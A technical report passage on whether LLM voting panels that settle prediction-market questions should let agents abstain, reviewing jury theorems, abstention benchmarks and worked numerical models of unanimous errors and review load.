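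*Label Augmentation with Reinforced Labeling for Weak Supervision* (2022) explains that the model removes items on which every function abstains, and that it may reach no decision when the functions' votes are tied. As with EARS, researchers are building a training set and can discard items without a label, but a market panel would have to send them to a person.

The model can estimate how accurate each voter is without knowing any right answers, because accurate voters tend to agree. Suppose three voters each choose between two labels and make independent mistakes. Let m₁₂ be the share of items on which voters 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then

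m₁₂ = (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1).

The other two pairs have matching equations, and solving all three together gives

(2α₁ − 1)² = m₁₂m₁₃ / m₂₃.

If all three voters are better than chance, this gives the accuracy of voter 1, and similar equations give the other two. But the method counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy, as the market study's agents show. Kota's figures imply that DeepSeek and Llama agreed on 1,079 of the 1,189 questions, DeepSeek and the OpenAI model on 1,044, and Llama and the OpenAI model on 1,022. The equations then give the following estimates.

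| Agent | Actual accuracy | Estimate from agreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82% | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 82% | 96% |
| Llama | 81% | 94% |

All three estimates are far too high. The largest error is for DeepSeek, whose mistakes overlapped most with those of the other two. With these estimates, the model would also give a unanimous answer a more than 99.9% chance of being correct, when the actual figure was 88%.

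The 2016 paper already describes a model that learns both how accurate labelling functions are and how they are correlated. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) notes that researchers have since proposed various models that learn both. When there are many labelling functions, such a model can detect that some of them repeat each other and give those less weight.

A forced-choice panel of three agents is too small to estimate how the errors overlap. It provides only three agreement rates, and the calculation above uses all of them to estimate the three agents' accuracies. The operator of a small panel therefore needs questions with known answers. Prediction markets have already settled thousands of contracts that could serve as these questions.

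### Karge's jury theorem for agents that vote only when confident

The Condorcet Jury Theorem assumes that everyone votes. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a version for agents that first learn how reliable they are, then vote only if they are confident enough in their ability. Each agent i has a fixed probability pᵢ of being right, which it does not know. It answers a series of practice questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. The practice improves its estimate of pᵢ but not its accuracy.

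After T − 1 practice rounds, the agent calculates its confidence, which is the probability that its accuracy exceeds some critical level, usually 50%. It votes on the final question only if its confidence is above a threshold τ. For example, suppose an agent starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then gets three of five practice questions right. The probability that its accuracy exceeds 50% is then about 0.66, so it votes if τ is 0.5 and abstains if τ is 0.75.

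To find the chance that the majority is right, Karge scores each right vote as +1, each wrong vote as −1 and each abstention as 0. The majority is right if the total is positive. A tie does not count as a win. If qᵢ is the probability that agent i passes the gate, the expected total is Σ(2pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. Karge then uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how likely a total is to fall far from its expected value. The result is that the majority is right with probability at least

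1 − exp( −(Σ(2pᵢ − 1)qᵢ)² / (2 Σ((T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4)) ).

Both sums run over all the agents. The terms in the denominator come from how much each answer can change the forecast of the total. An answer to the final question can change the forecast by at most 2, and squaring this gives the 4. An answer to a practice question affects only whether the agent will vote, so it can change the forecast by at most |2pᵢ − 1|.

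Karge also proves that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of agents grows. This requires that the agents' average accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin, and that the gate does not become so strict that competent agents almost never vote.

For small panels the guarantee is very weak. Take three agents that are each right 82% of the time and always vote, with no practice rounds. Then T = 1, every qᵢ is 1, and the expected total is 3 × 0.64 = 1.92. The bound is

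1 − exp(−1.92² / 24) ≈ 0.142.

The theorem guarantees only that the majority is right at least 14% of the time, while the exact figure is 91%. The panel would need 48 agents of this accuracy for the guarantee to reach 91%. With 19 practice rounds, the guarantee for three agents would fall to about 5%, even though the panel would be just as accurate. The bound is a valid worst-case result, but it doesn't help decide whether to trust a panel of three.

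Karge's simulations are more informative about the gate itself. In the main comparison, half the agents were right 35% of the time and the other half 75%, for an average of 55%. The agents went through 19 practice rounds, and Karge repeated each simulation 2,000 times. Panels with a gate chose the right answer more often than the same panels without one, and more often than panels whose agents were all right 55% of the time. This held even when the agents began with misleading beliefs about their own ability. But with a very strict gate, many of the better agents also stopped voting and the results got worse.

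The gate helped because it filtered out most of the less accurate agents. With τ at 0.5 and no initial view about an agent's accuracy, the agent passes if it gets at least 10 of the 19 practice questions right. Agents with 35% accuracy pass about 9% of the time, and agents with 75% accuracy pass 99% of the time. The average accuracy of the votes cast therefore rises from 55% to about 72%.

The theorem is a poor fit for the market study because it assumes that the agents' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed. In the market study, the agents often made the same mistakes. Karge leaves correlated sources of information and tests on actual language models to future work.

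The gate also measures an agent's general competence, not the evidence on a particular question, because in Karge's model the agent decides whether to vote before it sees the final question. An agent that is right 82% of the time would almost always pass the gate and vote on the Bitcoin question, whether the packet contained the actual price or only ten forecasts. The gate can remove unreliable agents from a panel, but Kota's abstain option is meant to identify questions on which reliable agents lack evidence.

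*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) comes closer to that situation. Strnad studies organizations whose members vote with tokens and can choose to use only some of their votes, and finds that partial abstention works well compared with handing votes to someone else. The model assumes that members use the information they have about a decision to calculate exactly how likely they are to be right, which Strnad calls a very strong assumption.

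A voter that knows it has a 50% chance of being right on a case should abstain. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, the same as an uninformative abstention, so its vote would add only noise and the panel loses nothing without it. A language model would need to recognize such cases from the packet it is given, which is much harder than tracking its past accuracy.

### Abstaining because voting is costly

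People also abstain for reasons unrelated to what they know. Voting takes time, and a single vote rarely decides a large election. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) models voters who abstain when the effort of voting outweighs the benefit they expect, which depends on how likely they think their vote is to decide the outcome.

If voters estimate that chance correctly, it shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, and eventually only people who lose nothing by voting turn out. The better candidate can then lose because the other side has more of them. Meir and Ghalme show that turnout can stay high if voters believe their votes matter whenever the race is close, however many people vote. But this pushes the election towards a tie. The better candidate becomes almost certain to win only if the expected margin shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, where N is the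 number of voters. If it shrinks faster, the chance of winning approaches 50%.

These results don't carry over to language-model panels, because the program calls every agent on every question and agents don't weigh the effort of voting against their chance of deciding the result. Meir and Ghalme distinguish their model from another explanation of abstention, the swing voter's curse, which depends on voters' beliefs about their own competence. A poorly informed voter may abstain to avoid tipping a close vote the wrong way, trusting better-informed voters to decide. An agent that abstains for lack of evidence resembles this voter more than one who stays home to save time. But if the program requires three matching votes, an abstention passes the decision to a person, not to the other agents.

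Cost can still affect a panel indirectly, because operators limit how much text a model may produce. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) counts a response as an abstention if this limit cuts it off, if the program cannot read it, or if it leaves the question unanswered. On multiple-choice questions, the limit cut off 10.4% of GLM-4.7-Flash's responses but none of Gemma-4-31B's. On a set of forensic tasks, models left 25% to 97% of the questions unanswered.

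None of these outputs necessarily means that the evidence was insufficient. A model may run out of space more often on hard questions, so a cut-off response can still be a warning sign. The operator can often get a complete response by raising the limit and rerunning the model, but a higher limit will not help if an agent abstains because the packet contains no price. A program should therefore record cut-off responses, failures and deliberate abstentions separately, even if its voting rule sends all of them to a person.

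## Whether models abstain when the evidence is missing

An abstain option helps only if agents use it on the right questions. An agent that never abstains votes as it would under forced choice, and one that abstains at random sends a random selection of questions to human review.

### Two kinds of error

An agent can misuse the abstain option in two ways. Let m be the rate of missed abstentions, which is the share of questions with insufficient evidence that the agent answers anyway. Let f be the rate of unnecessary abstentions, which is the share of questions with sufficient evidence on which it abstains. An ideal agent has m = f = 0. Under forced choice, m = 1 and f = 0.

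A model that should have abstained can still give the right answer. In the market study, most questions settled as NO, so an agent that returned NO whenever it found nothing useful would often have been right. To measure m, someone has to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, because knowing the right answers isn't enough. Kota had the right answers but did not label which packets had sufficient evidence, so we can't tell from the study how many of its questions called for an abstention.

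Unnecessary abstentions can outnumber justified ones even when f is small. If a share s of all questions lack sufficient evidence, the share of abstentions that are justified is

s(1 − m) / (s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f).

The table applies this to a hypothetical agent that answers 40% of the questions it should abstain on and abstains on 5% of the questions it should answer.

| Questions with insufficient evidence | Justified abstentions | Unnecessary abstentions | Share justified |
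|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 12 | 49 | 20% |

A benchmark in which half the questions are unanswerable resembles the first row, while a panel with a good search engine is closer to the other two. An operator therefore can't expect the share of justified abstentions on a benchmark to hold in use, though m and f may carry over if the questions are similar.

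### How often models miss an abstention

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, measured both kinds of error in models that use software tools. They wrote a program that generates pairs of tasks, one sound and the other differing in a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead. In one example, a user asks the model to brief them on a policy document after confirming that it is the approved 2024 draft. In the flawed version, the file's own data gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025.

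The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, one sound and one flawed, and Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the sound task and, in a separate run, declines the flawed one or asks for clarification. A model that always acts or always refuses passes no pairs, and one that acts at random passes at most 25%.

| Model | Sound tasks carried out | Flawed tasks declined | Both right |
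|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The mean in the last row gives an m of about 41%. It also puts f at no more than about 19%, because models failed that share of the sound tasks and some of those failures were mistakes rather than refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same overall score but would behave differently on a panel. Claude Opus 4.7 would probably miss fewer necessary abstentions but abstain unnecessarily more often.

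Some of these failures might disappear on a voting panel. In 17.8% of the runs on flawed tasks, the model took no harmful action but never said it was declining, which Liu and colleagues counted as a failure. A program that requires every agent to return YES, NO or an abstention would prevent this silence, but those models might still have voted YES or NO instead of abstaining.

A model's general ability poorly predicted whether it would abstain correctly. A model that completed the sound task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the flawed one (the mean correlation was −0.10). Newer Claude and Gemini models declined more of the flawed tasks than their predecessors did, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more of the sound tasks but declined fewer of the flawed ones. An operator who picks agents for their accuracy could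 therefore end up with agents that rarely abstain.

The newest models in this test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both have successors. There seem to be no comparable results yet for models released in the second half of 2026. The trend differs between companies, so it would be unwise to assume that the problem is solved in newer models.

### Training models to reason

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an older and broader benchmark, suggests one reason why better models might abstain less. It tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Its main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains (1 − m). Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama did hardly better than the smallest.

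On the benchmark, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where the training had made them more accurate on answerable questions. When a problem lacked a number it needed, they often made one up.

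Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at various lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then made it answer. Longer reasoning raised the model's accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish problems that can be solved from those that can't, yet fail to abstain on the latter. If so, part of the problem is how models turn doubt into an output, and a better output format might recover some of that doubt.

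The comparison rests on two pairs of fairly old models, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when Kirichenko and colleagues varied its reasoning effort. The scores also contain some error, because the language model used to identify abstentions matched human annotators' labels 88% of the time. This evidence is a good reason to test a reasoning model before putting it on a panel, but it is too limited to justify excluding all reasoning models.

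### When the retrieved documents fall short

Agents on a market panel answer from retrieved documents, so the missing evidence is usually a document that the search did not find. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labelled whether the text retrieved for each question contained enough information to answer it, then compared how models responded when it did and when it didn't. The larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Some smaller models did this too, and also abstained on questions that the text could answer.

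Those models are old now, but in the newer tests, models also had trouble with gaps and contradictions in their evidence. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, models did best when they lacked a tool that the task required, passing 67% of such pairs. They did worst when two sources contradicted each other, passing 28%. Some tasks had flaws that became visible only after the model had started using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the model went ahead even though a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped it, so a better search engine can't fix those failures.

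Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, took multiple-choice questions from two medical question banks and had GPT-4.1-mini delete details needed for the right answer. They presented the full and shortened questions with and without an abstain option, making four versions of each question.

They measured uncertainty by the number of options a model could not rule out. Suppose a model gives option y a probability of f(x)ᵧ on question x. One of their two scores for that option is

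s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)ᵧ.

They used 30% of the questions to find a cut-off score that about 90% of the right answers fell below. On the other questions, they kept every option that scored at or below the cut-off. A single remaining option means the model is confident, and a longer list means it is less certain.

Removing key details lengthened the list only a little. Adding an abstain option lengthened it much more, and the models abstained most when the details were also missing. GPT-4.1 was one of the exceptions, since its uncertainty did not always rise when it could abstain.

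Part of the increase may reflect the extra option, since a question with five options can leave a longer list than one with four. The small effect of removing details matters more for a forced-choice panel. If a model is almost as certain without the facts it needs, its votes will show little sign that those facts are missing. But GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove, and a model might still have worked out some answers from what was left.

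Machcha and colleagues also found that even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Showing the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step made little difference.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so language models should always guess, like students who lose no marks for wrong answers. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

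Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0. A model that has a probability p of being right expects p points if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is at least as good however small p is. Now suppose a wrong answer costs λ points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − λ(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only when p is above some target t, the penalty should be

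λ = t/(1 − t).

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence target and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

In the market study, a small penalty for wrong answers would not have made abstaining the better choice. Always answering NO would have been right 59% of the time, so guessing would have scored higher on average than abstaining unless the penalty exceeded 0.59/0.41, or about 1.44 points.

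The results from reasoning models fit this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of an open model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of its training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered the abstention rate. They suspect that rewarding definite right answers discourages models from expressing doubt. An earlier stage, in which the model learned from example conversations, had already lowered the rate on questions whose context lacked a key detail. The researchers suggest that few of the examples had such gaps.

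An operator can write a penalty into the prompt but can't change how the developer trained the model. The model also has to estimate p, which is hard if it fails to detect that the packet lacks the crucial fact. There seem to be no published measurements of how stated penalties affect a panel that reads retrieved documents, so an operator would have to try several penalty values on settled questions and measure m and f for each.

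### Wording the option

A panel designer who adds an abstain option also has to write instructions for using it. If a designer added a third output to Kota's prompt but left in the advice to use "best judgment" on ambiguous evidence, that advice would discourage the model from abstaining.

Telling a model when to abstain can help. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the question) listing the situations in which it should not give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, and the share of abstentions that were justified did not fall significantly. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

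When a model answers only "I don't know", the program has little basis for choosing what to do next. A typed abstention also includes a reason, and different reasons call for different actions. For the Bitcoin question, the reasons might be as follows.

| Reason | What the agent found | What the program could do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet happened | March 24 is not over | Wait and ask again |
| Source missing | March 24 has passed, but the packet holds only forecasts | Search again or query a price database |
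| Question ambiguous | The contract does not specify which exchange's price counts | Send the question to a person |

An agent could easily confuse the first two. If all ten documents are forecasts, it may conclude that the event hasn't happened yet when the search just failed to find anything newer. Every market in Kota's study had already closed, so "not yet happened" would always have been the wrong reason there. The program can catch this mistake without calling a model by comparing the current date with the contract's deadline.

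The instructions also need to specify when a lack of reports is evidence for NO, for example when reliable sources from after the deadline don't mention the event. An agent that requires an explicit denial would abstain unnecessarily on many such questions, but if it counted any lack of reports as a denial, it would answer NO whenever its search failed, when it should abstain.

The program could also check the evidence before asking for an answer. It could ask each agent to quote the passage that settles the question, and accept a YES or NO only if the agent finds one. This might help with models that receive the crucial information and ignore it. It might also use the doubts that reasoning models express and then drop, but not every doubt should count as an abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as well as in the final answer, a smaller share of the abstentions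 were justified. The problem was worst for s1.1, whose developers had trained it to question its own work.

If each agent separately checks the packet for missing evidence, one agent can catch a gap that the others miss. A single check for the whole panel takes less compute, but its mistakes affect every vote. No published experiment seems to compare a bare abstain option, a typed reason and a separate check on the same questions, so the choice among them still rests mostly on reasoning like this.

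### What "Too Early" means at UMA

UMA's own posts from 2025 suggest that its bot's "Too Early" output came to cover several reasons for withholding an answer. Kota describes the output more simply, as a principled way to abstain when evidence is insufficient.

UMA (2025) explains in *UMA Voting* that, in votes on disputed answers, an answer counts as "too early" if someone submitted it before the event was over, even if it later proves correct. If a football match ends at 4:20, an answer submitted at 4:19 is too early however large the lead. Voters have a separate option for answers that are unknown or evenly balanced.

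The bot uses the "Too Early" label more loosely. According to *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025), one part of the system searches the web or runs a short program to fetch a price or a score, and another part, the overseer, checks the result. The overseer can reject an answer because, for example, it lacks a citation or Polymarket prices imply at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. The system then tries again, and after four failed attempts it can mark the question "Too Early", wait five minutes and start over.

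A "Too Early" from the bot can therefore mean that the event isn't over, that the search found no good source, or that traders disagree with the answer the bot found. Retrying makes sense if the evidence will soon appear, but it does little for an ambiguously worded question. An operator who wanted to send such questions to a person would need a separate label.

UMA's figures suggest that the bot was very cautious. *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, June 2025) reports that the bot was right about 78% of the time overall and 95% of the time excluding "Too Early" and 50-50 results. UMA attributes most of the gap to caution. If the bot was right on 95% of the questions it answered with YES or NO, and the 78% counts everything else as wrong, then it withheld an answer on about 18% of the questions.

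Most of those 18% were probably not too early in the voters' sense. The bot ran only after a person had proposed an answer. People disputed 1.8% of all proposals, and more than 80% of the disputes were about timing, so people disputed only about 1.4% to 1.8% of proposals as too early. The 18% is a rough estimate, because UMA does not explain exactly how it calculated the two accuracies. Still, it is far enough above 1.8% to suggest that the bot often withheld an answer that a person had found.

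This caution had little downside because the bot was only an experiment. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) states that the bot made its proposals alongside the real process and did not settle any contracts. On a panel that does settle contracts, withholding 18% of answers would create about as many reviews as Kota's rule for split votes.

Better retrieval can reduce the need to abstain. UMA reports 99.3% accuracy on sports and asset prices, where the bot can fetch the result directly from a database. Kota likewise suggests sending the Bitcoin question to a price service instead of a general search engine.

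### Panels with an abstain option

All these results describe single models, except UMA's, which describes one complete system. A panel's performance also depends on whether its agents abstain on the same questions. If three agents each fail to abstain on 41% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and their failures are independent, at least one agent will abstain on 93% of those questions. If they all fail on the same questions, the figure is 59%.

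Liu and colleagues tested tool-using models separately, but their results give some idea of how much the models' results overlap. All 17 models correctly declined the same 9% of flawed tasks, or about 24 of 263. If the models' results had been independent, with the same average success rate, all 17 would almost never have succeeded on the same task. In 16 pairs of sound and flawed tasks, nearly every model completed the sound task and at most one declined the flawed one, where independent results would be expected to produce no such pairs.

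Different models tend to notice and overlook the same problems. Some of this overlap must come from the tasks, since an obvious flaw is easier for every model to spot. The result doesn't give a figure for a particular three-agent panel, because that would require each model's results on each task, and the tasks also differ from reading a packet and returning YES or NO. But it is a reason not to assume that an agent will abstain whenever the other two have missed a gap in the evidence.

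*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used several models to decide when to abstain. One model proposed an answer, and the others looked for gaps in its knowledge. In one method, the other models commented on the answer, and the system used their comments to decide whether to accept it. In another, they challenged the first model with conflicting information, and the system withheld the answer if the model gave in too often. The other models critiqued a single answer, so this work does not show what happens when every member of a panel can vote or abstain.

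No published experiment seems to have run one panel on the same questions both under forced choice and with an abstain option. A researcher could adapt the four-version design used by Machcha and colleagues by taking settled questions whose packets are known to contain the answer, removing the decisive documents from a copy of each packet, and giving both copies to all three agents with and without the option. The full packets would show how often each agent abstains unnecessarily, and the reduced packets would show how often all three fail to notice that the evidence is missing. The comparison with forced choice would also show whether the option changes the votes of agents that don't abstain. The counting rules in the previous section assume it doesn't.

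## Which unanimous errors an abstain option can expose

An abstain option can expose a unanimous error only if at least one agent notices that the evidence is insufficient. Kota inspected wrong answers from the market study and sorted their causes into five types. One type, in which a confident agent talks another out of the right answer, can occur only when agents read each other's reasoning. The other four can affect agents that vote separately, and the thesis illustrates each with a question that all three agents got wrong. The thesis gives no count of the errors of each type, so we can't tell how many of the 114 unanimous errors resemble any one example.

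### Four questions that every agent got wrong

In a retrieval failure, the packet lacks the fact that decides the question. One contract was on whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of Season 51 of the comedy show Saturday Night Live. He did, but the packet's ten sources listed confirmed hosts of that season without mentioning him, so all three agents answered NO.

Kota considers the agents' reasoning sound and the failure hard to detect, because the packet looked substantive. But an agent could have checked whether the lists covered the whole season. According to Kota, the articles either came out before the show announced Powell or didn't mention him. The packet gave each source's date, so an agent that checked the dates might have seen that a list was too old to include every host. Nothing in the packet would have prompted that check by indicating that a name was missing.

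The packet for a question about the S&P 500 had a much more obvious gap. The question was whether the US share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 19, 2025 and January 1, 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The agents noticed this and correctly reasoned that "forecasts do not count as evidence of an actual crossing", but all three still answered NO.

Kota calls this a temporal reasoning error, because the agents took a lack of reports from the period as a sign that nothing had happened. The agents had already noticed that lack, so with an abstain option they would only have to abstain because of it. A program could also detect it without a model, by checking whether any source is dated within the period.

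Kota reports that the same problem recurs on cryptocurrency and finance questions that need a price at a particular time. The thesis's results by topic imply that 11 to 24 of the 114 unanimous errors were on those two topics. Even if this problem caused all of them, they would be at most about a fifth of the total.

In Kota's example of a hallucination, agents were asked whether the word "Star" appears in the lyrics of Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*. The word does appear, but one agent invented a condition that "Star" had to be the name of a performer and answered NO with a confidence of 0.75. An agent that misreads a question in this way will probably not notice that it lacks evidence for the question it was actually asked.

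The other two agents answered NO because they did not find the word in the lyric sources. Kota describes the articles as covering the lyrics comprehensively, but the thesis's command for reproducing its main results requests only short extracts, limited by default to 2,000 characters. The agents therefore probably never had the full lyrics, and they could have noticed that a word missing from the extracts might still be in the songs.

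The last example is a misreading that all three agents shared. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill (a type of US tax and spending bill) to become law before January 1, 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House version and indicated that the Senate version would cut over $200 billion more. The agents saw that the cuts would probably exceed the threshold, but all answered NO because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

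Kota attributes this error to the models sharing a cautious tendency and misreading evidence that was in the packet. But the packet didn't say whether the bill had become law, which was a crucial fact, and all three agents pointed this out in their reasoning. An abstain option might therefore expose this error fairly easily.

The agents could also have worked out from the deadline that their reason did not support NO. The thesis came out in May 2026, so Kalshi had settled the question well before January 2027. If no bill had become law when Kalshi settled it, one still could have, so it would have been too early to answer. NO could have been final by then only if a bill with smaller cuts had become law first. UMA gives its voters the same general rule: a YES/NO market typically can't settle as NO before it expires, but it can settle as YES as soon as the event happens.

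### No evidence that it happened, or evidence that it did not

In all four examples, the right answer was YES and the panel answered NO. Four hand-picked examples can't establish how common this is, and the thesis does not report errors separately for YES and NO questions. But forced choice makes this mistake likely, because an agent answers NO both when the evidence shows that the event did not happen and when it finds no evidence that it did. With an abstain option, an agent can answer NO in the first case and abstain in the second.

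To do this, the agent has to know when a lack of reports is good evidence for NO. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, provide a test. Let S(q) be everything that question q is about, and S(E) everything that the evidence E covers. If the thing in question does not appear in E, the answer is "no" only if E is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E),

which means that the evidence covers everything the question is about. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". In the Powell example, S(q) is every episode of the season. A list of the hosts announced so far does not cover that, but a list of every episode's host would.

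Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B on 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. The examples in each pair had the same question and listed facts, and differed only in what the evidence covered. With a plain prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" on 37%, 41% and 76% of the examples where the right answer was "unknown". They did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete, as in the Powell example. Across the four main prompts, they answered "unknown" on 0% to 28% of these examples.

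A panel of these three models would have made many unanimous errors even though each could answer "unknown". With the plain prompt, on lists whose incompleteness was only implied, Gemma wrongly answered "no" every time, Haiku 87% of the time and Qwen 75%. All three must therefore have been wrong together on between 62% and 75% of those lists, depending on how much Haiku's and Qwen's errors overlapped. These are small models, and a panel of stronger ones might do better.

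The problem also appeared with real documents. Some questions were about the titles in two collections of conference papers. Min and colleagues told Haiku the rule and had it reason step by step. It answered "unknown" 98% of the time when it was given a complete list from only one collection, but only 28% of the time when it was given an incomplete list from both.

Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Qwen's rate of wrong "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but the share of examples on which it failed to give a justified "no" rose from 13% to 31%.

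*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks claims in articles that a language model has written, uses a stricter rule. The checking model may mark a claim as refuted only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence does not mention the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient". Agents that followed this rule would have abstained on all four of Kota's examples, but also on many questions where NO was right.

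Models find it hard to notice missing text even when they have the complete version to compare. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested this by removing parts of documents. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that saw both versions scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding added text, and their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on removed text. Models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. A panel's program could do something similar by adding a line to the packet, such as "No source is from after March 19, 2025". The program can do this only for gaps that a simple rule can detect, which would include the S&P 500 example but perhaps not the missing host.

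### A numerical model of missing evidence

The benefit of an abstain option depends on how often agents notice gaps and whether they notice the same ones. The market study has no data on either, so the following model uses invented numbers.

| Question type | Share of questions | Agent is right | Agent is wrong | Agent abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the packet | 80% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
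| Evidence missing | 20% | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Suppose that the agents' outputs are independent within each type of question, and that the program settles only 3-0 votes. Under forced choice, an agent that would have abstained has to vote, and these extra votes are right and wrong in the same ratio as the others. An agent is then wrong on 3/98 of the questions with evidence and on 5/7 of those without it. The share of unanimous errors among all questions is

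- under forced choice: 0.8 × (3/98)³ + 0.2 × (5/7)³ ≈ 0.073
- with an abstain option: 0.8 × 0.03³ + 0.2 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.025

Nearly all of these errors come from questions with missing evidence. The share of questions on which all three agents are right is

- under forced choice: 0.8 × (95/98)³ + 0.2 × (2/7)³ ≈ 0.733
- with an abstain option: 0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.688

All other questions go to a person.

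| Result | Forced choice | Abstain option |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous errors | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Review load | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| Accuracy on settled questions | 91.0% | 96.5% |

The forced-choice results are fairly close to the market study's (9.6%, 17.7% and 88.3%). Other invented numbers would come just as close, so the similarity does not show that a fifth of Kota's packets lacked the evidence.

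For every 1,000 questions, the abstain option adds 94 reviews. Of these, 48 expose unanimous errors, and the other 46 are of questions that the panel would have answered correctly and unanimously under forced choice. Most of those 46 occur because an agent abstains even though the evidence is in the packet.

The program loses most of this benefit if it also accepts two equal votes with one abstention. The shares of questions with this pattern are

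- votes right: 3 × (0.8 × 0.95² × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.2² × 0.3) ≈ 0.051
- votes wrong: 3 × (0.8 × 0.03² × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5² × 0.3) ≈ 0.045

The two matching votes are right only 53% of the time because agents abstain far more often when the evidence is missing. If the program accepted these votes, it would settle 7.0% of all questions wrongly without review, almost as many as under forced choice.

### When agents abstain together

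Now suppose that when the evidence is missing, the three agents either all abstain or all vote. Each still abstains on 30% of these questions. This would happen if 30% of the gaps were obvious to every agent and the other packets looked complete to all of them. When the agents do vote, each is wrong 5/7 of the time, as under forced choice. The share of unanimous errors is then

0.8 × 0.03³ + 0.2 × 0.7 × (5/7)³ ≈ 0.051.

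The abstain option now reduces unanimous errors only from 7.3% to 5.1%. For every 1,000 questions, it exposes 22 errors and adds 66 reviews, or three extra reviews per exposed error instead of two.

The next table shows how often each vote pattern occurs on the questions with missing evidence.

| Vote pattern | Forced choice | Agents abstain independently | Agents abstain together |
|---|---|---|---|
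| 3-0, wrong | 36.4% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| 3-0, right | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2-1 | 61.2% | 21.0% | 42.9% |
| Mixed | 0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| All abstain | 0% | 2.7% | 30.0% |

A mix of votes and abstentions is the most common result if the agents abstain independently, but it doesn't occur if they abstain together. The program can then detect missing evidence only when all three agents abstain.

When agents abstain jointly, a mix of votes and abstentions occurs only if the evidence is in the packet, so two matching votes with one abstention are right 99.9% of the time instead of 53%. An operator can't tell whether it is safe to accept this pattern without measuring how much the agents' abstentions overlap.

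More generally, suppose each agent abstains at rate a when the evidence is missing, and the ratio of right to wrong among its remaining votes is unchanged. If the agents abstain independently, a share (1 − a)³ of the unanimous errors on these questions stays hidden. If they all abstain on the same questions, the share is 1 − a. The table gives the unanimous errors among all questions for three abstention rates.

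| Abstention rate when evidence is missing | Unanimous errors, independent abstentions | Unanimous errors, joint abstentions |
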